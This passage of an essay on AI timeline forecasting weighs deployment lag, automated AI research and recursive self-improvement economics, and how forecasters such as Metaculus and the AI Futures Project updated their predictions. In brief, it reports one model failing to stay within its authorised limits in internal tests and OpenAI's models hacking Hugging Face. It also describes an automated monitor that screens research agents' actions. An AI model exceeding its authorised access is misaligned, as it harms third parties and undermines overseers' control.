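A second reply is that capable AI could do much of the work of integrating itself into a firm. People do this work now. Narayanan and Kapoor describe OpenAI engineers who work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to set up personalised advice on pesticides. If AI agents could connect the databases, test the results and train the staff, a firm would no longer have to wait for scarce engineers.

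This would shrink the lag without removing it. Suppose four of the eight years in the table are technical work and the other four are contracts, regulation and persuading people. If agents did the technical work four times as fast, it would take one year and the lag would fall to five, which is the shrinking-lag case. Making the agents a hundred times as fast would save less than one more year. There is little direct evidence yet on how the lag divides. The reply also depends on agents being able to handle an unfamiliar firm's messy files and unwritten rules, which Epoch AI's tests of real work suggest they can't yet do reliably.

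### Automated research as a way round adoption

The third reply is that AI can transform AI research without the rest of the economy adopting it. Only a few laboratories have to change how they work, and they build the tools themselves. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

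Anthropic rates its research and engineering tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August 2026 Claude was at AL4 ("leads") for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time, nearly six for each Anthropic employee.

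This is very fast adoption, and good evidence that a laboratory's own deployment lag can be months. The exact numbers are less certain. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the field has no standard method for measuring this, and that using AI systems to rate AI's work also carries risk.

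The research speedup also differs from the share of work that AI leads. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI help with the remaining tasks would raise that figure. Anthropic's own report from the same month, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

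For AI progress to keep accelerating, faster research has to produce models that speed up research even more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback must be to sustain itself without any more people or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

1. **The return to research:** how much algorithms improve, in proportion, for a given increase in research effort. The computing power needed to reach a given capability had been falling by two thirds each year, a threefold improvement. Research effort had also been growing about threefold a year, so the return is 1.
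2. **AI's contribution to research:** how much research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Call this x.
3. **The effect of better algorithms on capability:** about 6.5 index points each time algorithms become e (about 2.7) times as efficient.

Acceleration sustains itself if 1 × x × 6.5 is greater than 1, where x is the fractional increase in research productivity from each extra point on the index. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

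They then estimate x from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. Models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when Claude's effect on productivity was probably close to zero. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or about a 9% increase in productivity per point. The product of the three quantities is 0.56. At that strength, feedback still speeds up progress, but the acceleration would fade unless companies kept adding people and chips.

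Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was at most twofold, as Anthropic's August report implies, x is no more than about 4%. But that is an average over 16 points, and x has probably been rising. If the whole doubling came from the last five points, x would be about 14% over those points, almost at the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. A fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain wouldn't. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold, the return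 is lower and the threshold higher. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), written by two of the same researchers, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace makes strong feedback more plausible. But it doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself, since Anthropic was hiring quickly at the time.

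Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not affect the wider economy soon. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for economic output. AI might improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but slowly at messier work. But discoveries from the narrow work could also improve broad capabilities, for example if AI found a way for models to learn on the job.

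So automated research mainly shortens the first part of the forecast. If the lag stayed fixed at 8 years, cutting the first 12 years to 3 would still leave transformative AI 11 years away. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim, that AI can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

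Wide adoption may also matter less than they think. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity (growth without limit in the model) within six years. Davidson and colleagues call the simulation simple. It also starts with software research fully automated, whereas nothing at Anthropic was fully autonomous in August.

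### When the remaining tasks limit output

Economists have a more general reason to doubt that rapid progress in some tasks will transform the economy. In a weak-link model, production needs many different tasks, and having more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free cooking would still need someone to serve the food.

In the simplest version, every product needs the same fixed mix of tasks. If AI does a share *a* of the tasks at no cost, workers move to the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*).

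| Share of tasks automated | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If higher benchmark scores come from tasks that AI already does for free, they don't increase output, because the remaining tasks limit it as much as before. This is a gradual form of the separate bottleneck.

Real economies are more flexible, because people can partly replace expensive services with cheap ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which weak-link models assume is below one. In that case, as a task gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on whatever is hard to improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several papers in this tradition. Aghion and colleagues concluded in 2017 that AI could in principle cause runaway growth by generating ideas, but that sectors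 which are hard to improve would hold growth back. Later work applies the same reasoning to the steps of research.

AI laboratories have weak links too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training an AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. They call the result a "growth spurt", a rapid acceleration that stalls unless AI starts improving the other process as well.

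The same formula supports the opposite conclusion if automation continues until AI can do every task. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year. This adds about 1 percentage point to annual growth at first, 2 once half the tasks are automated, and 10 once nine tenths are. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues in its review of the debate that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so full automation is hard to reconcile with ordinary growth. The main dispute is therefore whether AI will remain unable to do some tasks, and for how long.

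The formula can't settle that, and more detailed models also rest on assumptions that partly determine the answer. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses one fixed number to describe how human and AI labour complement each other. It also leaves out rules that could reserve jobs such as judge or lawyer for people.

### When better AI takes longer to deploy

All four cases in the table assume that the lag stays the same or shrinks. It could also grow, because a more capable system can do more damage. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety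 tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

These decisions created a gap between what AI could do and what customers could buy. A restricted model's benchmark score may be accurate but still be a poor guide to the work people will soon use the model for. But the delays so far seem short compared with those in the table. For example, Epoch AI has already tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also paused some training after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Unlike a restricted release, which delays the use of a capable model, a training pause delays the model itself. President Trump rejected new rules, so it is unclear whether American law will add to either delay.

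Public opposition can also delay complements. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If fast AI progress makes voters more hostile, the 12 years for complements in the table could become 14, and transformative AI would arrive later than if progress had been slower.

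Faster capability growth might lead firms to wait longer before adopting AI. If reorganising around AI takes two years and a much better model arrives every six months, a manager may prefer to wait for a system that requires less reorganisation. Waiting postpones the firm's gains, though the eventual change may be quicker.

The lag would have to grow from 8 years to 12.8 to cancel the whole 4.8-year gain in the first case. Laws requiring a person to approve every medical or financial decision might lengthen it that much, but a few shelved models wouldn't.

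But close supervision doesn't always take much human time. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by the company's research agents before it happens, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for review, and people looked at about 50. If other firms and their regulators accepted automated checks like these, stricter oversight would add little to the lag. A hospital or a bank would probably first need better evidence that the monitors catch the mistakes that matter.

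## How far should the misses move a forecast of transformative AI?

A missed benchmark forecast is evidence for earlier transformative AI only if the miss was more likely in a world where transformative AI is near than in one where it is far off. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. They think a surprisingly high benchmark score had a 60% chance if transformative AI will arrive by then and a 40% chance if it won't. The score was 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so their odds go from 3:7 to 4.5:7, and their probability rises to 39%. If they thought the score equally likely in both cases, their probability should stay at 30%. Erdil is close to that position, because he thinks AI can do very well on benchmarks long before it transforms the economy.

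This person should also count the same evidence only once. If they treat high scores in mathematics, coding, hacking and computer use as four separate surprises, they multiply their odds by 1.5 four times and reach 68%. But if a single better model produced all four scores, they should multiply only once, which still gives about 39%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, traces several of his own misses to common causes. In August 2025, he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it was 94% by September. He explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step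 as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If he moved his date for transformative AI at the same time, the old misses give him no reason to move it again. But a forecaster can correct their benchmark forecasts and forget to change the date, so the two are worth checking separately.

### A worked example

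The forecaster described earlier expected transformative AI in 20 years, then learnt that AI was gaining capabilities in 60% of the time they had allowed. Their date moves 8 years earlier if the whole forecast was too slow, 4.8 years earlier if only the wait for capable AI was too long, and not at all if something else was the bottleneck.

Suppose the forecaster assigns probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% to these possibilities. The expected shift is 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 4 years. These probabilities are illustrative, and the table shows the expected shift for others.

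| Whole forecast too late | Only the capability part too late | No effect | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 4.0 years |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 4.6 years |
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 3.4 years |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 5.6 years |
| 10% | 25% | 65% | 2.0 years |

The probability of "no effect" matters most. Moving 20 percentage points from the capability column to the whole-forecast column adds only 0.6 years, while moving them there from "no effect" adds 1.6. Someone who wants to improve their estimate would therefore do best to ask first whether capability is holding transformative AI back, and then whether their other assumptions were also too slow.

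The shifts in the table also depend on the size of the surprise. If AI were gaining capabilities in 80% of the expected time instead of 60%, every shift would be half as large.

Most forecasters publish a median, which reacts differently from an average. With the first set of weights, the new date is 12 years away with 20% probability, 15.2 with 50% and 20 with 30%. The median is 15.2 years, which is 4.8 years earlier than before. If "no effect" had more than half the weight, the median wouldn't move. In real forecasts the median moves more gradually because each of these dates is uncertain, but it can still stay stable when the forecaster's view has changed.

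### What the expert panel did

In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most people's estimates barely changed. About 15% raised theirs by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by that much despite the high benchmark scores between the two surveys.

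In 2026 the experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35% chance. That is roughly their probability of transformative AI by 2040, since the usual definition of the term mentions the agricultural revolution.

The panel's date for AGI can't be compared with an earlier one, because the institute first asked for a date in 2026. Panellists gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this if it happens. AGI here means a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert put the probability at 80%. If it happens, they expect it in 2050, with a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. People often quote 2050 without that condition. Someone with all these views would have an unconditional median of about 2057,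 because they also think there is a 20% chance that it won't happen this century.

In the same survey, the experts' median forecast for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, 20 years before their median forecast of 2050 for AGI. AI may already have reached the software milestone, or be close to it. If so, and if the gap is still 20 years, the surprise should move their AGI forecast to about 2046 or 2047.

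The panel's 2025 answers about "rapid" progress by 2030 don't help measure the change. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, and someone who answers 30% for a scenario may be certain that most of the panel won't choose it. The institute corrected its description of these answers in *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the problem.

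### What Metaculus did

Metaculus has a longer record. One of its questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, is about a single system that can do several different kinds of task. A harder one is about the "first general AI system". The table shows the median dates.

| Forecast | Weakly general AI | Time left | First general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | October 2027 | 32 months | July 2032 |
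| Metaculus, August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later, even though AI was beating forecasts on many tests. Then, within four months, it moved nine months earlier. Over the whole period it ended almost where it began, while the forecast date for the harder question moved 21 months earlier.

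A forecast date can move later just because time passes and nothing happens. The question's rules may also matter. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* requires developers to demonstrate a suitable system or credibly claim to have one, so a forecaster might think AI is improving quickly and still doubt that any company will bother to do either.

The crowd moved its forecast much further in response to earlier surprises. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median had moved about 25 years earlier since early 2020, to January 2026. That month has passed and the question is still open. This is a reason not to assume that a large move is correct, though it doesn't prove that the crowd overreacted, because a median should be too early half the time.

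### What the AI Futures Project did

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, mostly because of changes in the modelling. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

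Some of that second move came from the project lowering its estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about half a year.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the date in three ways, using time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo thought uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027.

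All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the project admits that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be. The forecasts from August onward also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some forecasters had already assumed this, but the project hadn't made it clear, so its older and newer dates may not be strictly comparable.

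The largest change in forecasts came in November, after METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median forecast had been around 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

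The project moved its forecast so far because the result had been very unlikely under its own model. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. Suppose someone had given a 10% chance to a faster model, under which the result had a 40% chance rather than 4%. Seeing the result would raise their probability for the faster model to about 53%.

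Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but thinks many people were only making an update they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. Anyone who had believed those descriptions should have updated much less in November. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

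### The case for a large update

Forecasters have underestimated other AI achievements as well as test scores. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that the institute's panel was more optimistic, with its median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years.

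Some deployment forecasts were also too low. Most forecasters on the panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined run rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but according to Todd, it had already reached $100 billion by July. If deployment had been falling further behind capability, we would expect these forecasts to have been too high.

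The more important argument is that AI may be speeding up its own development. If so, the error in a forecast that assumed constant progress would grow at an increasing rate, rather than at the steady rate expected if the forecaster had only chosen the wrong speed. Small misses now would then imply much larger ones later, and even scaling the whole forecast to today's pace would underestimate later progress.

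This argument depends heavily on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't fully check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence." The low end of METR's plausible range for the overall acceleration is also only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, it is speeding up progress by about 1.2 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues used for May in one version of their forecast. In that case, there might have been no acceleration since May to explain.

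### The case for a small update

AI may be advancing fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days. A forecaster who sees only the 50% horizon could move their date for transformative AI much earlier with little justification.

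Naam's comparison of benchmark extrapolations with real work relies on data from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has released less detail. So the best evidence for acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, and the best evidence against it from two of its competitors. Both sets of evidence could be accurate if Anthropic is ahead, or if AI speeds up measurable progress more than it speeds up ordinary work.

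The economy has also changed less than the scores. Todd correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Suppose another forecaster had expected scores like today's and large economic effects to arrive together in 2030. The scores came about four years early without the effects, so the forecaster should shorten their estimate of the time needed to reach such scores and lengthen their estimate of the lag between the scores and the effects. These two corrections could largely cancel out.

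People who agree about the evidence can still predict different dates. In an earlier AI Futures Project post, Lifland wrote that the biggest difference between his and Kokotajlo's broader judgement about automated coders was probably "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to 2027 or perhaps 2028, and Lifland felt that it would take longer.

### How the answer depends on the definition

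The wording of the milestone can matter more than any of these surprises. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Wesney, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. This 69-year gap is hard to justify, since occupations consist of tasks, and it is far larger than the margin by which any benchmark has beaten its forecast.

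A large update is most reasonable for automated AI research, because the work resembles the tests and AI laboratories adopt their own tools within months. For a forecaster who had expected a 12-year wait and gives an 80% chance that the benchmark surprise applies in full, the expected shift is 3.8 years, or nearly a third of the wait. Lifland's move from about 2030 to 2027 was much larger in proportion to the wait, but he was responding to a measurement of AI development itself as well as to test scores.

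The benchmark surprise changes the forecast less for AI that can do all office work. Moving the panel's date from 2050 to 2046 or 2047 shortens the wait by about a sixth. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, mainly because they expect automated researchers to build it quickly. Someone who doubts that automated researchers will do so should stay much closer to the panel's date.

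Forecasts of fast economic growth need the smallest adjustment. A forecaster who gives a 65% chance that capability isn't the bottleneck, as in the last row of the table of weights, should move a 20-year forecast by about 2 years. Economists' forecasts give some support for a small adjustment. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s was still only 3.5% a year. Metaculus forecasters expect AI to have a much larger effect, with a median of 7.4% annual growth in world output five years after AGI, though only 35 people answered that question, compared with about 1,900 for the date of the first general AI system. Someone who shares their view should move a growth forecast by more than 2 years, because on that view capability is the main bottleneck.
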